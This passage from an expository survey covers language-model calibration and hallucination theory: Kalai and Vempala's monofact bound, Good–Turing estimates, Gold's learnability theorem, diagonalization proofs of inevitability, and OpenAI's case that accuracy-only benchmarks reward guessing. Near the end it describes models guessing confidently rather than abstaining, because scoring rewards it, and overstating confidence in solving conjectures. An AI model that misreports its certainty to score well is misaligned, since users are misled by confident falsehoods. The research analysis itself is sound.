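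Accuracy also affects the Brier score, but it doesn't fully explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143, so its lower actual score means its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning seemed to help, as GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. This doesn't conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' result, because a model states its confidence after reasoning and can take the reasoning into account.

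Other tests found larger errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material buried it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model was well calibrated on its proof tasks, although the best three had average errors of only 0.12 or 0.13.

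The largest error was in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 9, or 10%. It often mistook a plausible first reduction for most of a proof. Its estimates were still useful for choosing problems, since it resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

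## Hallucination and facts that appear once in the training data

The calibrated model in the birth-month example will still name the wrong month eleven times out of twelve when it writes a sentence about that birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated model generates falsehoods. The bound depends mainly on the monofact rate, which is the share of training statements that are facts appearing exactly once.

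### Estimating what a sample lacks

The theorem relies on an estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next item from a source does not appear in the sample. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose someone collects 20 sentences, each stating a person's birthday. Six are about Albert Einstein, five about Marie Curie, three about Charles Darwin and two about Alan Turing. The other four come from local obituaries of four different people. Four of the 20 sentences state a fact that appears once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20%. The next sentence from the same source has about a one in five chance of giving the birthday of someone new.

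Removing each sentence in turn and treating it as the "next" one shows why. If the sentence is about Einstein, Curie, Darwin or Turing, its fact still appears among the other 19, but if it is about one of the four people from the obituaries, its fact does not. The "next" sentence is therefore new 20% of the time.

The monofact rate is a share of statements, not of distinct facts, so it is 20% in the example even though four of the eight people appear only once. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many facts are absent from the training data, and the estimate would still be 20% if a model remembered all four obituaries perfectly. In Feldman's theorem about memorization, by contrast, a learner loses accuracy by forgetting such facts.

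### The bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala's result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement when it writes without a prompt. The training data contain n documents, and there are at least e^m false statements for every true one.

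The proof has three main steps. First, the monofact rate is close to the missing mass, and the last term allows for error in this estimate. Second, a calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in the source. Third, the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and very few are true, so nearly all of that probability falls on false ones.

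In the previous section, calibration meant that a model's confidence in its answers matched how often they were right. Kalai and Vempala instead compare how often a model generates a statement with how often the source contains it. They group the statements that the model is equally likely to generate and replace each statement's true frequency with the average for its group. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match these averages. The evidence that base models are calibrated when they answer questions therefore only indirectly supports the premise that they are calibrated in this second sense.

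Two extreme models illustrate the inequality. A model that only recites facts from its training data never hallucinates. But if the missing mass is 20%, this model gives zero probability to statements that make up 20% of the source, so its miscalibration is at least 20% and the bound is zero or below. A model that generates every plausible statement with equal probability is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but almost everything it writes is false.

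The table shows an example with 10,000 documents, δ = 0.05 and m = 10 (about 22,000 falsehoods for every truth). The monofact rate comes from an experiment described below, and the miscalibration is an assumption.

| Term | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 27.65 |
| Miscalibration | −5.00 |
| 3e^(−10)/0.05 | −0.27 |
| √(6 ln 120/10,000) | −5.36 |
| Lower limit on the hallucination rate | 17.02 |

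With a billion documents, the last term would almost vanish and the lower bound would rise to 22.4%. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so no general lower bound could be much higher than the monofact rate.

### The premises

The theorem treats documents as independent draws from a source that never changes. It also makes four assumptions about facts:

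- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- False statements far outnumber true ones.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected frequency in the source.

Real training text violates the first two assumptions, but Kalai and Vempala chose them to show that a model can hallucinate even when its training data is ideal. Errors in the text would give a model more falsehoods to repeat. However, Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might lower the minimum hallucination rate, for example if models hallucinate less when documents contain several facts.

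The fourth assumption limits the theorem to arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It excludes arithmetic, since a model can learn the rules and work out statements it has never seen, and it excludes the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day. A relaxed version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average one, but multiplies the third term by r. In the example above, r = 100 would raise that term from 0.27 to 27 percentage points and make the bound vacuous. Differences that large are easy to imagine, since people are far more likely to eat lunch in their own city than in a distant one. In such cases, the bound is informative only if the ratio of falsehoods to truths is much larger.

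### Generating text and recognizing valid text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later extended the analysis to prompts and abstention in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), which followed the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The *Nature* paper connects generating text with deciding whether a given text is valid.

Half the examples in this task are valid texts from the training source, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to accept a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. With |V| valid texts, the theorem states that

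generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures calibration, not the confidence level as in the earlier bound. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the source.

Suppose the only question is the birthday of one person who is absent from the training data, so one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the examples, which is 50% of them. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%. If the model always named the same wrong date instead, its error rate would be 100%, but δ would be 1 and the lower limit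 would be zero.

The factor of two comes from comparing the two tasks. A random error that the model wrongly accepts has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. For rejected texts, the proof uses calibration. If these texts make up 30% of the source, a calibrated model must also give them a total probability of 30%, and the valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.

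By Błasiok and colleagues' argument, minimizing log loss should make δ small. If δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of all accepted texts would lower the loss. Researchers with the training data could measure δ fairly easily by comparing how often the model accepts training texts with how often it accepts texts it generates. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their own measure of miscalibration is intractable to compute for many models.

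### Birthdays, capitals and references

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. They prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers the data do not contain. One can therefore imagine choosing those answers at random after training has finished. On average, any classifier then misclassifies half of the examples about unseen questions, and doubling this gives the missing mass.

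If 20% of the birthday statements in a training set appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's bound would be useless here at 99% confidence, because with only 364 wrong dates per person, its third term subtracts 82 percentage points. The corresponding term in the newer theorem subtracts only 0.5. But that theorem requires far more data, because another term subtracts 90 percentage points for 10,000 training examples, 12 for a million and 0.5 for a billion.

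The predicted error rate applies when users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday, which appears many times, therefore counts more than a birthday that appears only in one obituary, and users who ask mostly about obscure people should see more errors than predicted.

Training data mention most national capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem does not predict this success, because a lower limit near zero is compatible with almost any error rate. For example, few references to books and articles should be singletons, since authors, publishers and indexes list the same works, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, as when a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

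The reduction also covers errors from poor models. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which end in the same two words. If both openings are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. Including such errors helps explain why some models fail on facts they have often seen, but it makes the theory harder to test. When the singleton rate is low, accurate answers fit the theory and frequent errors can be attributed to a poor model. A low error rate could contradict the theory only in a category with many singletons.

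### Experiments with controlled training data

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), later published in *PNAS*, presented the first experiments on the relationship. Miao and Kearns repeated true facts different numbers of times and drew independent samples from the resulting collection. They controlled the monofact rate by changing how unevenly they repeated the facts.

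The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a line from the film database IMDb giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. After training on 10,000 lines, a model generated 10,000 more, and any that did not match a true line counted as a hallucination. As the monofact rate, the share of training lines that appeared only once, rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

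A slope of one half is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration rises too. With the values of δ and m used above, a model with a monofact rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50% should have a miscalibration of at least 44%. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration increased with the monofact rate, but they were varying the terms of the inequality to see whether hallucination rose or fell, not "strictly checking" it. When they tried to treat the bound as an equation, the coefficients changed with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

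Bigram models also make errors unrelated to missing facts. If a director made two films, a bigram model can start a line with one film and finish it with the other's genre and year. Models that used more of the preceding text memorized more and hallucinated less, so the monofact rate alone did not determine how much a model hallucinated.

The researchers then fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models on collections of 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer, in one of several wordings. T5-Small hallucinated less and learned faster when fine-tuned on data with a lower monofact rate.

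The researchers deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating some training examples. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-Small normally for the first two-thirds of the run, then gave a random 5% of the examples ten times their usual weight. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Errors on prompts that asked for a specific fact stayed near their earlier level, but they would have kept falling without the repeats, so the intervention left the model somewhat less accurate than normal training would have.

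The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repeats came.

| Models | Repeats late in training | Repeats early in training | Repeats at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Less hallucination | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |

In the GPT-2 models, early repeats reduced hallucination by 8–10%. The theorem predicts none of these differences. If miscalibration rises by ten percentage points, the theorem's lower limit on hallucination falls by ten, but the hallucination rate itself can fall, stay the same or rise. The improvement in T5 and the deterioration in GPT-2 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. Miao and Kearns suggest that late repeats help because they concentrate the model's probability on statements it has learned well, a hypothesis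 about training that is separate from the theorem.

They also proposed a version of the bound that replaces miscalibration with a quantity measured on the training sample, so nobody needs to know the true source. As stated, this version fails for a model that reproduces its training data in the original proportions. The model's probabilities match the training frequencies exactly, so the replacement term is zero and the bound stays close to the monofact rate, even though the model never hallucinates. The original bound avoids this problem because it compares the model with the source, which contains facts the sample lacks. Measuring the frequencies on text held back from training would restore that comparison.

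Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. That is a fair description of the relationship's direction in bigram models and small fine-tuned models. But many other accounts also predict more errors on rarer facts, so the direction alone gives the theorem little support. A direct test would have compared the measured hallucination rate with the right-hand side of the inequality in each run.

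### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Suppose there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen statements (those absent from the training data), and each unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Then on average at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of the unseen statements a model generates are false, whether or not it is calibrated. With 22,000 unseen statements for every true one, that fraction is more than 99.99%.

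In this setting, calibration matters only because it forces a model to produce new statements. Nearly all of these are false because of the assumption that nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. A model with an innovation rate of zero avoids these errors, but it can only repeat statements from its training data.

Das and Srivastava also worked out when Kalai and Vempala's bounds become vacuous. One version drops the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. Its error term grows with the number of training documents n, and the bound becomes vacuous once n exceeds |U|/K − 1. This happens at about 22,000 documents when there are 22,000 unseen statements per truth, and at a few hundred documents for birthdays. The version that keeps the assumption has no such limit on n, but it is vacuous for failure probabilities below 2K/|U|.

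Their own bound under the weaker premises does not weaken as the training data grow, but it divides the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. If there are 10,000 true statements and the missing mass is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least about 0.002% of the time, minus a small correction. The result shows that adding data is not guaranteed to eliminate hallucination, but it gives no useful estimate of the rate.

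One experiment tested the link between innovation and hallucination by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share that failed closely tracked the share that was new. But the judges did not check whether the texts were true, so the experiment reveals little about invented facts.

### New statements that are true

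The same premises imply that models should almost never make discoveries. With m = 10, the expected probability that a model generates a true statement it has not seen is at most about 0.005%. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out this consequence in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, and note that AI models contributed to major mathematical discoveries while they were working on the paper. Kalai and Vempala could reply that mathematical truths are systematic and lie outside their theorem. Uzunoglu and colleagues answer that many discoveries begin with plausible guesses, which don't fit well with either systematic truths or the facts the theorem covers.

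They change the fourth premise by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. Each has a probability between α and β of being true. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a model that generates frontier statements will produce, on average, between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery. Statements outside the frontier still follow the original premises.

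If calibration error and sampling error are negligible, the expected rate of discovery is at least α(1 − ρ) times the monofact rate and at most β times it, where ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. The bounds also assume that the model doesn't give frontier statements the same probabilities as statements it has seen. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and a monofact rate of 30%, the discovery rate would lie between 1.5% and 15%. Facts that appear once are thus a sign that the source contains statements missing from the training data, some of which may be true and guessable.

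In a materials science test, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They trained the models on materials from a November 2024 version of a public database and tested them on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. An answer counted as a discovery only if it matched the formula exactly. In the second domain, regulatory genomics, the models had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of activity.

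Discovery increased with the monofact rate in both domains. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the materials after training at a monofact rate of 0% and 27.8% at a rate of 100%. The trend persisted when the researchers fixed the number of different element combinations in the training set. On unseen materials from the same database version as the training data, hallucination rose along with discovery, as the theory predicts. After three or five passes through the data in the second stage of training, calibration error increased with the monofact rate, but discovery no longer did.

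These predictions could have failed, but they were only loosely tied to the theorem. In the materials test, a "monofact" was a combination of elements that appeared once, rather than a fact that appeared once. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as repeats because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. The researchers also set the monofact rate by choosing which examples to include, so the sample was not drawn independently from the source and its monofact rate did not estimate the missing mass. If the other terms were negligible, discovery should have been near zero at a monofact rate of zero, but the model still found more than a fifth of the materials. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, and they tested the direction of the effect, not the numerical bounds.

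### What a test on a full pretraining corpus would need

None of these experiments measured the monofact rate of the text developers use for pretraining. Measuring it would require counting facts that appear in many different wordings across trillions of tokens. Several groups have counted something similar.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever the two names it connects appear in the same sentence, then trains models on the same text. This method misses facts spread over two sentences and includes sentences that mention both names without stating the fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of people and things in a random 10% of the documents in the main pretraining mixture for OLMo 2, an open model. This sample works for common names but not for facts that appear once in the full collection, because each has a 90% chance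 of being absent from the sample. The study also dropped every name with a count of zero, since the software might have failed to recognize it.

*LUMOS* (2026) comes closest to testing the theorem. It uses exact text matching across the entire OLMo 2 pretraining mix to find names that appear exactly once. But counting names can miss facts that appear once, because a well-known person's name may appear thousands of times while a particular fact about that person appears only once. Testing what a model knows about rare names also measures memorization, whereas the theorem concerns facts the model never saw.

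Other work links frequency to accuracy without testing the bound. In an OLMo model trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) examined whether counts of word sequences in the RedPajama training data help identify false answers. Neither paper compares a monofact rate with a hallucination rate while also measuring miscalibration, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a full pretraining corpus.

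Removing duplicates from the training data can also distort the monofact rate. If the 20 birthday sentences used only one wording for each person, deduplication would leave eight sentences, each appearing once. The monofact rate would jump from 20% to 100%, even though the chance that the next sentence from the source names someone new would stay the same. Researchers would therefore need to count facts before deduplication. Even then, websites that copy one another would violate the assumption of independent draws.

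A test limited to birthdays still seems feasible with an open base model, since dates have a standard form. Researchers could find a million sentences that state a birthday, count how many people appear once, and give the model the openings of new sentences from the same source. They could measure δ from the same data. With a singleton rate of 30%, Kalai and colleagues' theorem would imply an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ. A rate clearly below that would show that real text or models violate one of the theorem's premises, most likely the premise that nothing else in the training data helps a model guess the date.

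## Whether hallucination is inevitable

The monofact bound covers only calibrated base models and arbitrary facts. Some theorists have gone further and concluded that no language model can stop hallucinating. OpenAI disagrees, because a model can always decline to answer. The theorists' proofs build on much older work, including a 1967 result about learning grammar from examples.

### Learning a language from correct sentences alone

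E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of strings and asked when a learner could identify a language from its strings. The learner receives the strings one at a time, in any order, with every string appearing at least once, and guesses a language after each one. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if some algorithm, given any language in the class, always reaches a correct guess that it never changes afterward.

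Suppose L₀ contains all strings made up only of a's, L₁ adds the strings with one b, L₂ adds those with two, and so on. L∞ contains every string of a's and b's. No learner can identify every language in this class. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) proves this by constructing, for any learner, a sequence of strings on which it fails. The sequence contains only strings from L₀ until the learner settles on L₀, then includes strings with one b until it settles on L₁, and so on. If the learner fails to settle at some stage, the sequence stays within that stage's language forever, and the learner never identifies that language. If it settles every time, it changes its guess infinitely often, and the whole sequence is a presentation of L∞, which it never identifies.

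Many cognitive scientists took this as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar, because children seem to learn without being told which sentences are ungrammatical. In Johnson's example, a child who hears only correct English concludes that English also allows "Kicked Mary the boy", and nothing the child hears would contradict this. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the general argument. The input leaves many grammars open, yet learners reliably find the right one. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do so, so learners must have biases specific to language.

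Language models are a counterexample to the last step. They are pretrained on text in which no sentence is marked as ungrammatical, and transformers have no grammar built in. Yet OpenAI noted when announcing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave parentheses unmatched. The prediction that a learner without linguistic biases would fail was therefore wrong. This doesn't settle how children learn, since a model reads far more words than any child hears.

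Language models don't contradict Gold's theorem, because they don't meet its conditions. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* argues that Gold's definition is too strict because it requires success on every possible presentation of a language, including sequences designed to mislead. Pretraining text is closer to a random sample, in which the absence of a kind of sentence is evidence that the language doesn't allow it. If sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy" made up one in 10,000 English sentences, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of a million would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Training with log loss uses this evidence, because any probability a model gives to sentences that never occur leaves less for those that do.

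Theorists knew this long before large language models existed. According to *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016), Gold noted that the proof failed if the examples came in a helpful order, and in 1969 Horning obtained a positive result for learners that use probabilities. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) describes Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi's 2007 framework, in which a learner can identify the right language from correct sentences without tight constraints on the possibilities.

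Gold's theorem also concerns classes of languages, so it doesn't imply that any particular language is too complex to learn. As Johnson explains, a class with only one language is trivially learnable, because a learner can guess that language every time. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is also learnable, however complicated their grammars are.

### Generating valid text without identifying the language

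A model can write valid sentences without identifying the exact language. In the example above, a program that writes ever longer strings of a's always produces valid strings, whichever language is the correct one. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can do something similar for any list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite. After receiving enough strings from one of the languages, the algorithm produces only new, valid strings.

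The algorithm considers more and more languages from the list and discards those that don't fit the examples. It then looks for remaining languages that are contained in every remaining language before them on the list, and writes from the last one it finds. The examples eventually rule out every language listed before the true one that lacks some of its strings. From then on, the algorithm always picks a language contained in the true one, so everything it writes is valid.

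Such an algorithm may write only a small part of the language, like the program that writes only a's. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for many classes of languages and a broad family of generators, no algorithm can eventually produce every valid string and no invalid ones. To cover all of L∞, a generator must at some point allow any number of b's, even if it has seen only strings with three or fewer. Those strings could also have come from L₃, where four b's would be an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes this work as showing that a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

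The trade-off is between complete coverage and complete validity, and no one needs a language model to have either. A model could leave out one valid sentence in a billion and write one false one in a billion without contradicting the theorem. The theorem gives no rate at which errors must rise as coverage grows, so it is untestable as stated. (Kalai and Vempala's bound does give a rate, but needs stronger assumptions about facts.)

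The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees strings labeled as invalid, because it will eventually learn that four b's are an error in L₃. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that such examples make full coverage without errors possible for any list of languages. Post-training supplies some of this information when raters or automatic checkers reject an answer.

Amin Karbasi and colleagues reached a parallel conclusion about automated detection in 2025. Their detector has to decide whether a model ever produces anything outside the true language. They proved that this is possible only when the language can be identified, so a detector given only correct statements fails for most classes of languages. A detector that is also given labeled errors can succeed for any list of languages. Real detectors have an easier task, since one that catches most false answers is useful even if it can never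 certify a model as free of errors.

### A truth constructed to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known argument for inevitability. The argument doesn't depend on the training examples leaving any answers undetermined. The paper represents the truth as a function f that gives the only correct answer to every question, and it counts a model as hallucinating if the model's answer differs from f's on at least one question. It then applies diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets.

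We can list all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 to be different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to be different from model 2's, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
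| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. A program that can run the models can compute these answers, so the constructed truth is computable. To produce infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to the nth question differ from the answers of the first n models. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the thousandth is wrong about every question from the thousandth on.

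The proof works for any family of models that a program can list, such as all models that run in polynomial time. It also works for a list of one model, so Xu and colleagues conclude that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some computable truth.

But that truth need not match the real world. If question 1 asks whether Paris is the capital of France and model 1 answers "yes", it is wrong in the table only because the construction makes the correct answer "no". For a single model, one could construct such a truth by contradicting each of the model's answers. The theorem shows that for every model there is a possible set of correct answers that it would get wrong, but it doesn't show that the actual answers are such a set.

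The proof assumes only that a program computes a language model's answers, so it applies equally to a spam filter. Xu and colleagues nevertheless infer that language models without external aids cannot be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. That does not follow, because a program's safety depends on how often it fails in the situations where it will be used, and the theorem gives no information about those situations.

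Xu and colleagues also list real tasks that exceed a model's computing time. One is to write out every string of n characters using two letters. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ such strings, so no person could finish either. Other tasks, such as finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total, are out of reach in general only if P ≠ NP. These limits are real, but a model that can't finish a calculation doesn't have to invent a result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability, such as recalling birthdays and book titles.

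They also concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that the theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Many assistants now have such tools.

No finite test could contradict the theorem as stated. It doesn't specify which questions a model will get wrong, how often it will be wrong, or how that rate depends on the model's size. Even if a model answered a billion questions correctly, the constructed truth could still differ from its answer to the next one. Measured hallucination rates, whether high or low, are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem.

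### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That confuses the number of questions a model gets wrong with how often people ask them. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it makes a mistake only about once in every million times someone asks it a question.

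Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalized and proved this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They let each question have several acceptable answers and assume that training questions come independently from the same source as later ones, each with an acceptable answer. Then, for any truth and any source of questions, some training method makes the probability of error as small as one likes, given enough data. The theorem holds even if no program can compute the truth, and it is compatible with the result about infinitely many errors.

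The proof uses a method that memorizes the training answers and gives a blank response to every other question. Its error rate is at most the probability that a question did not appear in the training data (the missing mass), which approaches zero as the training data grow.

The amount of data needed is enormous. Suppose questions are written with 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of them are no more than 20 characters long. The formula then requires about 10³⁴ examples to guarantee, with 99% probability, an error rate below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues show that this number can't be reduced much without assumptions about the structure of language. They say that the theorem is meant only to rebut the argument from diagonalization, and that developers would need less data under realistic assumptions.

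The rebuttal succeeds on those terms. If a model makes frequent errors, the diagonal argument cannot be the reason, and the cause has to be sought in the data, the training method or the available computing time. But Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem is no better as a forecast than the negative one. It gives no reason to expect low error rates from models trained on realistic amounts of text, because the missing mass may still be large.

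Both results also depend on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. Suzuki and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is not on the list of acceptable answers. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a program that always printed it would never hallucinate, and no diagonal argument could show that every program must hallucinate.

### When it pays to guess

In its announcement, OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because "language models can abstain when uncertain". It also argues that abstaining does not require a large model. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how confident it should be. A model that always declines is useless, so the practical question is how many errors remain when a model still answers most of the questions it can answer correctly.

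According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models often fail to abstain because the usual scoring rewards guessing. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none.

- If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above 0.
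- If a wrong answer also costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p > L/(1 + L).

Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, the guess earns slightly more on average than saying nothing. With a penalty of 1 point for an error, it loses 0.99 points on average.

The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score under this kind of scoring whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

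OpenAI's announcement gives results for two 2025 models on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The table shows what each would score per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers, if its answers stayed the same.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
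|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. The newer model still abstains far too rarely. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so even with a penalty of 1 point, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

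These models were not told about a penalty, which makes the comparison a little unfair. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions to each question and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) One model can then be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas if the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do well under some penalties and badly under others.

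### A test with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues carried out a case study of this proposal for their *Nature* paper. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the study's code, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under different instructions about abstaining. The stated penalties were 0, 1, 3 and 9. Without mitigation, scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9.

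A model can always score zero by abstaining. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A model with accurate confidence estimates would not lose points on average if it abstained whenever its confidence was below the threshold for that penalty. These models either had inaccurate confidence estimates or did not act on the stated penalty.

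The case study can show which method ranks higher under a given score. A technique that makes a model abstain more often may lower its accuracy but raise its score if errors are penalized. Developers who compare models only by accuracy would then reject a technique that reduces hallucination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also claims that hallucination survives post-training because developers optimize their models for tests that reward guessing. The case study doesn't test this claim, since it changes the scoring of finished models, not their training. OpenAI's announcement is more cautious than the paper and says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

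OpenAI's own figures show that a developer can reduce errors before the benchmarks change. The share of wrong answers fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini while most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy. That weakens the claim that the leaderboards are a serious obstacle, although OpenAI may have accepted a disadvantage that other developers would not. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement. Training otherwise identical models with different rewards would be a better test, and researchers have done this on a small scale.

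### Training with a reward for abstaining

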